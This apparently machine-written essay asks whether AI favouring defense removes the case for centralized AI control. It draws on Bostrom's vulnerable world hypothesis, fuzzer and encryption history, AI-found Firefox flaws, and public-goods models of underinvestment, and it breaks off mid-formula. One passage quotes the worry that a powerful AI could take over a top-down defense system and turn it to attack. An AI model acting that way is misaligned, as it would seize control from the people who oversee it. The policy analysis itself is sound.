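# Does a defense-favoring AI balance depend on coordinated investment in defensive technology?

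## What does it mean for AI to favor defense, and why does that bear on central control?

The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with the resources a defender needs to stop the attack. Scholars of war developed the idea to describe how hard it is for one country to take another's territory. Writers on cybersecurity borrowed it, and it is now common in debates about advanced AI, because the same system that helps a hacker find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner find it first.

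Whether AI favors attack or defense affects who should control it. Some people expect AI to make mass destruction cheap and protection against it hopeless, so they conclude that one government, or a small group of governments, must hold the technology. Others answer that defense can keep pace, so nobody needs that much power. But even if defense can win, there may still be a case for some central control, because someone has to pay for the defenses, and separate companies and countries may not.

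### A ratio of costs

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a numerical example that the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones published in 1995. If a state must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a state that has spent $1 million on defending itself, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense, because stopping the attack costs a third as much as mounting it. If the attacker could win with $500,000, the balance would be 1:2 and would favor offense.

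Lynn-Jones's definition implicitly assumes that the ratio stays the same at every scale, so that an attacker needs $6 million against a defender's $2 million. But the ratio may change with scale. For example, attackers can go around a wall that covers only half of a country's border, so a wall along the whole border gives much more than twice the protection for twice the money. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, avoid the assumption by measuring the attacker's costs against the forces that the defender has actually deployed, which allows the ratio to differ from one level of spending to the next.

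Garfinkel and Dafoe turn this into a formula. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the degree of success the attacker can expect from that pair of investments. Pick a level of success, S*, that the attacker would settle for. The balance is then

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

which is the defender's spending divided by the least the attacker could spend and still expect S*. This puts the defender on top, the reverse of Lynn-Jones, so a larger number means an easier attack and the $3 million case comes out at 1/3. Success need not mean total victory. Someone who sets out to black out a power grid may manage part of it, or have only a certain chance of managing any, and the formula covers both.

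### Whose attack, on what, and for what end

Nobody can work out the cost of attack or defense without first specifying the attacker, the target and the goal. Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017) compares both sides' costs for Stuxnet, the malicious program with which the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. It concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, while setting the nuclear program back by less than three months, even though people often cite such operations as proof that attackers have the upper hand in computing. Breaking into a network is cheap, but making centrifuges fail in a chosen way takes detailed knowledge of them, much of which engineers share without writing it down, so the attackers needed spies on the ground as well as hackers.

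Slayton adds that the ratio leaves out how much each side values the target. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at far more than they spent on attacking or protecting it. A defense-favoring balance makes an attack expensive, but an attacker who wants the result badly enough may pay anyway.

Each contest between attackers and defenders has its own balance. The online essay *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* contrasts this with the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which has one value for the whole world. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that a single AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. "AI favors defense" therefore has to mean something like "for the attacks people most fear, prevention takes fewer resources than attack,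 given the AI that both sides have", and it could be true of bank fraud but false of engineered pandemics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also describes how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question.

### If offense wins

The case for central control assumes that attackers would beat defenders in at least one very destructive kind of attack. The best-known version of the argument, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is about technology in general. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If bombs were that easy to make, many cities would be destroyed, because some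 people would want to destroy one and no threat of punishment would deter them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

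- States cannot watch their territory closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few ("the apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

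Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize such a world. One is to restrict technological development. Stopping it entirely would mean ending invention nearly everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom does favor differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but not as a complete answer. Another way is to change what people want. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, since some weapons would need just one willing user.

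That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and Bostrom holds that a general ability to stabilize the world requires both. Preventive policing means intercepting anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom sketches a version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed, and officers step in when the software detects something suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance is also necessary, in his view, because a single state that declined to police its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that kills billions elsewhere, and because states themselves may have strong reasons to strike first.

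Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he calls confident disbelief unreasonable. He also gives no overall verdict on whether the world should adopt surveillance or world government, which could entrench a despotic regime with no rival left to show a better way.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on an online forum, applies the same reasoning to AI with fewer reservations. It starts from the premises that advanced AI could plausibly let people make cheap and enormously destructive weapons, and that the cost of training a given level of AI falls quickly. If both hold, the number of people able to build such weapons keeps growing, and policing them becomes more invasive the longer governments wait. The essay proposes that the United States and China monopolize the most powerful systems early and deny them to everyone else. It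 argues that defensive investment cannot replace this monopoly, because attackers need only one weapon that defenders cannot counter.

### The reply that defense can keep pace

In Bostrom's framework, a period of vulnerability ends when technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop an attack from doing unacceptable damage. If AI brings that about, the world can be safe without universal surveillance.

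Vitalik Buterin co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and originated d/acc, a program for decentralized defensive technology. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he objects that people who discuss the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could help. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a top-down defense system and use it to attack.

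The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position from a less dramatic view of the technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks, and they warn that drastic interventions could make matters much worse. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they state explicitly that their argument about misuse depends on the offense-defense balance.

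One commenter on the essay about offense-dominant weapons argued that cheap weapons are useful because rulers exploit people who cannot threaten them, though the commenter doubted that any weapon would let a terrorist cell defeat an army. This reply to the argument for monopoly does not depend on defense, but few defenders of decentralized AI would want to rely on it. Most need defense to be affordable, and if it is, the argument for monopoly loses its main premise.

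### The back-door argument

A favorable ratio such as 3:1 makes protection cheap, but it helps only defenders who buy that protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity, notes that an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing, whatever the balance between them.

Three economic terms help explain whether defenders will buy defensive technology. A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who passes, whether or not they helped pay for it. *Free riding* is benefiting from a good without contributing to it, as when a housemate cooks in the shared kitchen every evening but never cleans it. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of someone's choice that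 falls on other people and is not reflected in the price. For example, when someone burns damp wood to save on fuel, the price of the wood doesn't include the harm the smoke does to the neighbors.

Bostrom describes an extreme externality, in which an action saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of under 1 percent would tempt half the world. In the same paper, he discusses states that free ride by letting others bear the cost of cutting emissions, and his remedy is a global institution that could compel every state to do its part.

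That last move, from free riding to a central authority, can be made about defense as well. The result is an argument that lets centralization in by the back door, after the reply about defense has shut the front one:

1. Defense wins only if people build certain tools, such as secure software, disease surveillance and ways of checking that AI developers keep to agreed rules, and deploy them in time.
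2. Those tools are public goods, and separate actors, each deciding for itself, will provide too little of them.
3. Only central provision makes up the shortfall.
4. So there is a justification for some centralization even in a world where defense can win.

This argument requires only threats that people could afford to stop but might not, whereas the argument from offense-dominant weapons requires a weapon that nobody can stop. This argument also has more steps that someone could reject. Someone who thinks companies will protect themselves because breaches are expensive will not fully accept the first two steps, and someone who expects charities or groups of firms to cover the gap will reject the third.

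### Four degrees of centralization

The word "central" in steps 3 and 4 could mean several things, which differ greatly in how much power they give a government. In defense against engineered pandemics, for example, a government might only pay for the work, through grants to the laboratories and health agencies that do it (central funding). It might also decide what the researchers work on (central direction of research). It might decide who may use AI models powerful enough to help design a pathogen (central control of access). Or it might allow only one organization, its own or one it supervises, to build the most advanced AI (exclusive control of AI development).

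Some proposals for exclusive control are fairly detailed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership of companies and governments that could eventually absorb the largest training runs and receive the most advanced chips first, or even exclusively. It acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses a similar plan, which it calls the "Monopoly strategy", and rejects it because rivals could see the facility by satellite, would be alarmed, and could attack it before the project succeeded. It instead proposes combining deterrence, limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and containment.

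An argument for central funding does not by itself justify a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most intellectual work), points out that a government could regulate several competing projects and require strong security from all of them without merging them. The note concludes, with great uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The merged project could adopt checks and balances, but it would have no Western competitor to hold it to them, and it could set them aside once it had become very powerful.

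## Does defense keep pace by itself, or only when someone pays for it?

The back-door argument begins with the claim that defense wins only if people build certain tools and deploy them in time. In the best-documented cases, defenders caught up with attackers because somebody spent money on it, and often only after attackers had done a lot of damage. These cases weaken the objection that attackers have gained new weapons many times and defenders have usually caught up without any special program.

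### The case that the balance rarely changes

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that history contains little evidence of large changes in the offense-defense balance, even when technology changed enormously. Anyone who expects AI to upset the balance therefore needs strong evidence.

Tabarrok's main example is computing, which has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Viruses and ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) still cause trouble, but they threaten only a small part of the internet's economic value, and no country has gained a decisive advantage. Someone in the 1970s who learned that terrorists and lone criminals would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced would probably have predicted disaster for computer security. Tabarrok makes a similar argument about biology, where reading a human genome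 costs about a millionth of what it once did, yet biological attacks have not become noticeably more common or more harmful. He also points to deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013, which vary widely from year to year but show almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

Tabarrok first explained this stability by noting that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have their own secrets to protect. He later gave a more general explanation, by analogy with "peak oil". In the early 2000s, forecasters projected an oil shortage forward and predicted that civilization would collapse, but they ignored the substitutes that people would turn to as the price rose.

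Forecasts about new weapons can go wrong in the same way. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot at an American president, because assassins no longer had to get close. The Secret Service responded with an armored car and bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that worked and cost less than the losses it prevented. A new weapon therefore costs the defender at most the value of the target, and the more valuable the target, the more its owner can afford to spend on protecting it.

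This is a good argument against projecting one side's progress while holding the other's fixed. But it implies that defenders will pay to keep up, not that they don't need to. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020. He counts this as stability because it roughly matches the growth of the economy plus the growth in the share of it that is online. Still, forty years of growth at that rate makes the budget almost five times as large.

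The argument also works best when whoever would suffer the loss can order the defense. The navy can decide how to protect its carriers, but a hospital can't rewrite the software it buys. The argument also assumes that defenders have an affordable countermeasure and time to install it.

### Who paid for fuzzers and encryption?

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. A crash often points to a flaw that an attacker could use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite fuzzers as an example of a superhuman tool that society has already absorbed. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them for free. Yet they became core tools of defense, partly because defenders have deeper access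 to the systems they test.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that when companies began to use fuzzers on a large scale, attackers did find flaws faster, as some people had feared. Defenders gained more in the long run, through better fuzzers and projects such as Google's OSS-Fuzz, which devotes substantial resources to testing widely used open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). Kapoor and Narayanan write that the "cyberdefense ecosystem" largely funded these tools. Somebody had to pay for them, which fits the first step of the back-door argument, but no central authority had to take charge, which counts against the later steps.

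All that testing still missed some flaws. Researchers have thoroughly fuzzed FFmpeg, software that nearly every major video service relies on. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it, introduced in 2010, that every fuzzer and human reviewer since had missed.

Defenders had a harder time with computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that worms completely upset the balance between attack and defense for a short time. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies recovered by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing software automatically, strengthening browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan find it plausible that government action to improve security could have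 reduced the harm in the meantime.

Encryption is harder to fit into Tabarrok's account, because an invention clearly moved the balance. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key first, which is impractical for a shop with a million customers it has never met. Public-key encryption uses two linked keys. The shop publishes one, so that anyone can encrypt a message to it, and keeps the other private to decrypt what it receives. Working out the private key from the public one should take far more computation than an attacker can carry out. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, with support from the US National Science Foundation.

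During the Second World War, teams of codebreakers read messages that governments went to great lengths to protect. A few decades later, an ordinary person could download encryption that, as far as the public knew, no government could break. Thieves have mostly had to bypass the encryption, for example by tricking people into revealing their passwords.

The US government tried for a time to limit the defensive use of encryption. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that every product include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and policy changes eventually ended the restrictions.

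Tabarrok's measure would not show a change like this. He looks at the share of the internet's value that attackers endanger. That share could be just as small without public-key encryption, because people would keep their money and business offline. Better defense can lead people to put more wealth online while the fraction lost to attacks stays the same.

### What happens when both sides spend more

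AI makes it cheaper for everyone to find flaws in software, which has much the same effect as increasing both sides' budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that such an increase helps attackers at first, when both sides are investing little, and defenders later, when both are investing a lot. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A small example shows why. Suppose a program has 10 flaws. The attacker finds any given flaw with probability *a*, the defender finds and fixes it with probability *d*, and the two search independently. The attacker needs just one flaw that the defender has missed. For any given flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't is a(1 − d), so the chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

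1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^10

| Chance that attacker finds a flaw | Chance that defender finds it | Usable flaws on average | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.1 | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 | 10% |

Suppose a system has ten flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find 10 percent of them, the attacker finds about one, which the defender has probably missed. If each finds 50 percent, the attacker finds about five, and the defender has missed about half of those. The attacker runs out of options only when the defender finds nearly all the flaws. Raising both sides from 50 to 90 percent only returns the defender to the odds it had when both were at 10 percent.

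A defender still has reason to spend before it can spend a great deal. Against an attacker who finds half the flaws, a defender who goes from finding 10 percent to finding 90 percent cuts the attacker's chance of success from nearly 100 percent to 40 percent. Attackers gain the initial advantage only when both sides increase their effort together.

Defenders may not adopt the new tools, as Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone stress in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. In the fifth row of the table, only the attacker has adopted them and is practically certain to get in.

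Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is almost the same as this example, and they discuss how much its simplifications matter. One simplification is that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because it can fix the flaws they both find. In the extreme case, where both sides put in equal effort and find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has none left to exploit.

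The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. But programmers add them all the time, so defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The attacker also does better when there are more flaws. If a program had 100 flaws instead of 10 and each side found 99 percent of them, the attacker would have a 63 percent chance of success.

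The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, where a defending army too small to cover the whole border leaves gaps that a larger one could close. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took critical advantage of the gap.

Missile defense probably works differently. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting and the defender fires one at every incoming missile, then 1 missile in 10 gets through, or 100 in 1,000. More spending on both sides therefore lets more missiles through, unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors so densely that no path remains open, and they would probably get in each other's way before that. Whether more spending eventually favors defense depends on whether the defender can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens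 to future work, so their result alone gives no reason to expect that more spending on both sides would eventually favor defense against an engineered pandemic.

### Has Firefox run out of flaws?

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser offers a rough test of whether defenders can find nearly every flaw. In April 2026, Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* (zero-days are flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about) that it had searched Firefox's code with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. Until then, Mozilla had thought it unrealistic to eliminate every flaw attackers could use, so it aimed to make attacks so expensive that only organizations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Now it declared that "the defects are finite" and that developers would finally be able to find them all.

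Six months later they had not. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of which Mozilla rated high-severity, according to the Japanese news site Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). On November 5, OpenAI announced a security research model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026).

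Comparing 271 with 167 is a poor way to judge how fast the supply of flaws is shrinking. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group certain flaws found by its own staff under one entry but now lists each separately, and they caution that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. The 81 flaws are better evidence, because a later search with another model found many serious problems after the first had found hundreds. Mozilla may still be working through a finite set of flaws, or new code may be adding more. Mozilla also warns that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand, and that the complexity of bugs might then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them.

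The work had kept Mozilla's team busy "around the clock" since February, and the company told other developers that they might have to put everything else aside to do the same. Anthropic contributed early access to its model. The searches can be cheap. For under $20,000 in total, Carlini and colleagues ran theirs a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. Fixing the flaws is slower. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, partly because people were checking the most serious reports by hand to avoid overwhelming the developers.

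### Attainable and realized balance

The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla's optimism in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), writing that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

His condition separates two meanings of the claim that AI favors defense. The *attainable* balance is how the costs of attack and defense would compare if defenders bought the best protection they could and installed it in time. The *realized* balance is how those costs compare with the protection defenders actually have. In the ten-flaw example, a well-equipped attacker has a 9 percent chance against a defender who finds 99 percent of the flaws and is almost certain to succeed against one who finds 10 percent, though the program is the same and both defenders could have bought the same tools.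 In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, R(D) gives a different balance for each level of defensive spending D. The attainable balance is the best value defenders could reach, and the realized balance is the value at their current spending.

The first step of the back-door argument is about the realized balance. It can be true even if Mozilla is right about the attainable balance, because many organizations lag far behind Mozilla. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that businesses and governments would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025, but note that some companies spend heavily and many others very little.

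The distinction also matters in biology, where a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that attackers have the advantage. If they do, the reason could be that no affordable defense exists, in which case extra funding would achieve little unless it produced an invention, as it did with encryption. Or affordable defenses may exist but too few people have bought them, in which case paying for more of them might be enough.

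### What the historical record can't show

Tabarrok's evidence shows that people have generally bought enough protection to carry on with trade, government and ordinary life, which is a reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse. It is weaker evidence that the balance between offense and defense stayed the same, because deaths and damage are poor measures of that balance.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage, because small armies are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. The costs of war therefore don't rise steadily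 as attack gets easier, and war deaths could stay flat even when the balance changes a lot.

Spending is equally ambiguous evidence. Andrew Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that people have taken faster growth in defenders' budgets than in attackers' as a sign of offensive advantage. By that reasoning, the steady growth in the US military's cybersecurity budget might mean that defense was getting harder. Lohn adds that offense can also be expensive and that estimates of its cost vary widely.

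Attacks may also be rare for reasons that have little to do with defense. Murphy and Stone think that many poorly protected companies have escaped attack so far because there are too few skilled hackers, and AI could remove that limit. Tabarrok's biological example has a similar weakness. If new technology cut the cost of an attack from a thousand times what any terrorist could afford to a hundred times, there would still be no attacks, and the record would look stable until someone could afford one.

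The historical record also has a survivorship bias. Anyone who can study six centuries of records lives in a civilization that survived those centuries, and would see an unbroken history whether the danger had been tiny or the civilization had been lucky. The records are therefore weak evidence about the risk of an attack that ends civilization. They are better evidence about smaller harms, such as bank fraud, because plenty of people remain to record them.

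Even if the balance between offense and defense always recovers, many people can die before it does. Annual deaths in war have ranged from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 people, which in a world of 8 billion would mean 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year.

How bad the adjustment is depends on how fast each side moves, and attackers' tools have recently improved very fast. Anthropic's researchers asked two of their models to turn Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Only a month before publishing that result, the researchers had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

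Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end, but they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous". Anthropic therefore gave the model first to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available. Murphy and Stone report that companies that neglect security tend to increase their spending sharply after a successful attack. A retailer can usually survive an attack and invest afterward, but an engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone had paid for the defense.

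## Why would markets supply too little defense?

Step 2 of the back-door argument is that separate actors will provide too little defense. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, makes a similar claim in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He writes that many kinds of safety are roughly public goods and that the current market undersupplies them.

Bostrom and Buterin both want protective technologies to advance faster than dangerous ones, but Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that neither explains how markets would come to favor the protective ones. Bostrom addresses his advice to inventors, funders and regulators who care altruistically about the long run. Buterin concedes that maximizing profit won't automatically lead to the right technologies, and asks developers to choose more carefully what they build. Nielsen would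 like self-interest to help motivate protective work too. His example is Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, presumably because more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic.

In economic theory, how much markets undersupply a kind of defense, if at all, depends on who benefits from it and how separate efforts combine. Some kinds of defense attract too much money.

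### A tool worth five times its price

Suppose a tool for finding and repairing flaws in a widely used program costs $10 million to build. A hundred firms rely on the program, and the tool would save each of them $0.5 million. Together they would save $50 million, but a firm that built the tool alone would lose $9.5 million, so nobody builds it.

If all 100 firms split the cost, each would pay $100,000 and gain $400,000 after costs. Even 21 firms could pay for the tool and each make a small profit, but each would gain more by letting the others pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that such a subgroup has no good way to punish free riders, because withholding the good would hurt its own members too.

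The number of firms matters as well as the total benefit. If four firms shared the same $50 million benefit equally, each would receive $12.5 million, and any of them would gain by building the tool alone, though each might wait a while, hoping another would build it first. The economist Mancur Olson explains in *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry, that small groups can also bargain, because each member notices what the others do. In a group of a million, each member receives a millionth of the benefit of its own contribution, and nobody notices if it stops contributing.

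A large group can still get its tool if one member has enough at stake. Suppose one of the 100 firms is a cloud provider that would save $12 million. It builds the tool, comes out $2 million ahead, and gives the other 99 firms $49.5 million worth of protection for free. Olson called such a group "privileged" in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Google's testing of open-source software may be an example. Olson also describes an "exploitation of the great by the small" in military alliances, where the members with the most to gain carry a disproportionate share of the cost.

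But the large member buys only as much defense as serves its own interests. Suppose an improved version of the tool would cost another $5 million and save every firm a fifth more. The cloud provider would gain $2.4 million and the other firms a combined $9.9 million. The improvement is worth more than twice its cost, yet neither the provider nor any other firm will pay for it. A privileged group therefore gets some defense, but often too little.

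### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The tool in this example is all or nothing, but many defenses depend on how much effort each of several parties makes. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that the shortfall in such cases depends on how those efforts combine. Hal Varian applies the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using city walls as an illustration. If a wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work, it is a total-effort good. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, the wall is a weakest-link good, and the builder who does least determines how safe the city is. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, they are a best-shot good.

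In Varian's model, each firm chooses an effort x. It receives

P(F) · v − c · x

where v is what the firm gains if the system works, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and P(F) is the chance that the system works, given the combined effort F. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the firms' efforts.

Suppose each of 100 firms would lose $10 million if a shared system failed, and every $1 million spent on defense cuts the remaining chance of failure by 63 percent (P = 1 − e^(−F), where P is the chance that the system doesn't fail and F is spending in millions of dollars). A firm keeps spending as long as another dollar cuts its expected loss by more than a dollar, so it stops when the chance of failure falls to 10 percent.

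| How efforts combine | Total spending when firms choose separately | Chance of failure | Total spending that is best for all | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $2.3 million | 10% | $6.9 million | 0.1% |
| Best shot | $2.3 million | 10% | $6.9 million | 0.1% |
| Weakest link, identical firms | $230 million | 10% | $230 million | 10% |
| Weakest link, one firm with only $2 million at stake | $69 million | 50% | $229 million | 10% |

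When security depends on the firms' total effort, they together spend only $2.3 million, the same as a single firm would, although together they stand to lose $1 billion. Spending another $4.6 million would cut their expected losses by $99 million. As more firms join, actual spending falls further below the best level, which rises with the number of firms while actual spending doesn't. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) describes a similar result for networks, in which some users can end up making all the effort while the rest free ride.

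Varian adds that the wrong party may do the work. Whoever gains most per dollar spent makes the effort, even if someone else could do the same job for less. A bank might spend heavily to protect itself from a flaw that the program's developer could have fixed in an afternoon. Lian Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding backup can even make a system less reliable, because people who share a task may leave it to one another.

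In Varian's model, markets also undersupply best-shot goods, where only the largest effort counts, because the firm making that effort weighs only its own losses. Vaccines are roughly best-shot goods, since the best one can protect everyone and weaker candidates add little. One rich funder can fix the shortfall without persuading anyone else to contribute.

In the weakest-link case, by contrast, identical firms each spend $2.3 million and the outcome is as good as it can be, because a firm that spends less lowers its own protection too. The chance of failure stays at 10 percent only because reducing it would require all 100 firms to spend more. But the firms can get stuck at a lower level of spending. If 99 of them spend nothing, the hundredth gains nothing by starting, so zero spending is also a stable outcome, as is every shared level between zero and $2.3 million each. Varian shows that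 the firms reach the highest of these levels if they decide in turn and can see what earlier firms spent.

A shortfall returns when one firm has less at stake than the others. In the last row of the table, a supplier with only $2 million at stake stops investing in security when the chance of failure has fallen to 50 percent, and the other 99 firms have no reason to go further than it does. Giving those 99 firms more money for their own security would achieve nothing. Someone has to pay the supplier to do more or set a standard it must meet.

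Real supply chains are more fragile than this model because any supplier can fail, including the good ones. If a product depends on 20 suppliers, each independently reliable 98 percent of the time, the whole chain works only 67 percent of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). If one supplier raises its reliability to 99.9 percent, the chain works 68 percent of the time. If all 20 do so, it works 98 percent of the time. Each supplier's improvement helps more when the others are already reliable, so a careful company may gain little until the rest catch up.

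### When defense only moves the attack

One firm's protection can help other firms, but it can also hurt them when attackers turn to easier targets. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) reports the standard result that firms invest too little in security when it benefits others and too much when it harms them.

Suppose a gang will rob one of two banks of $10 million, and each bank can buy a better vault for $2 million. If neither buys one, the gang picks at random and each bank expects to lose $5 million. If only one buys, the gang robs the other. Buying a vault therefore cuts a bank's expected cost from $5 million to $2 million if the other bank hasn't bought one, and from $10 million to $7 million if it has. So both banks buy, and each has an expected cost of $7 million. Together they have spent $4 million on vaults, but the gang still steals $10 million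 and is still equally likely to rob either bank.

This result holds only if the gang is certain to rob somebody. If two good vaults would make it give up, the same $4 million would prevent a $10 million loss. Criminals who send the same fraudulent email to everyone are more like a gang that might give up, since each protected target lowers their income. A state that wants one particular secret won't be diverted to another company. Private spending on protection is wasteful only to the extent that attackers have a fixed amount of effort and many equally good targets.

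Attackers can also shift from one method to another against the same target. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve, models an attacker who divides a fixed effort between a method that the defender can detect and one that it can't. In the model, harm through the undetectable method always rises when the defender spends more on detection. In a numerical example, it rises from 0.15 to 0.40, in arbitrary units. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection "feeds the tail", meaning that it adds to the harm from rare, irreversible disasters.

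However, the paper's numbers also support detection. Harm through the detectable method falls from about 0.93 to almost nothing, so total harm falls from about 1.08 to 0.40. Whether detection is a bad trade depends on how much worse a unit of undetectable harm is than a unit of detectable harm.

### Sharing what attackers reveal

Defenders learn from every attack, and what one learns could help the others. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (James Bono, 2026), sharing these lessons can determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

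The model gives the chance q that an attacker breaks in at one point as

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

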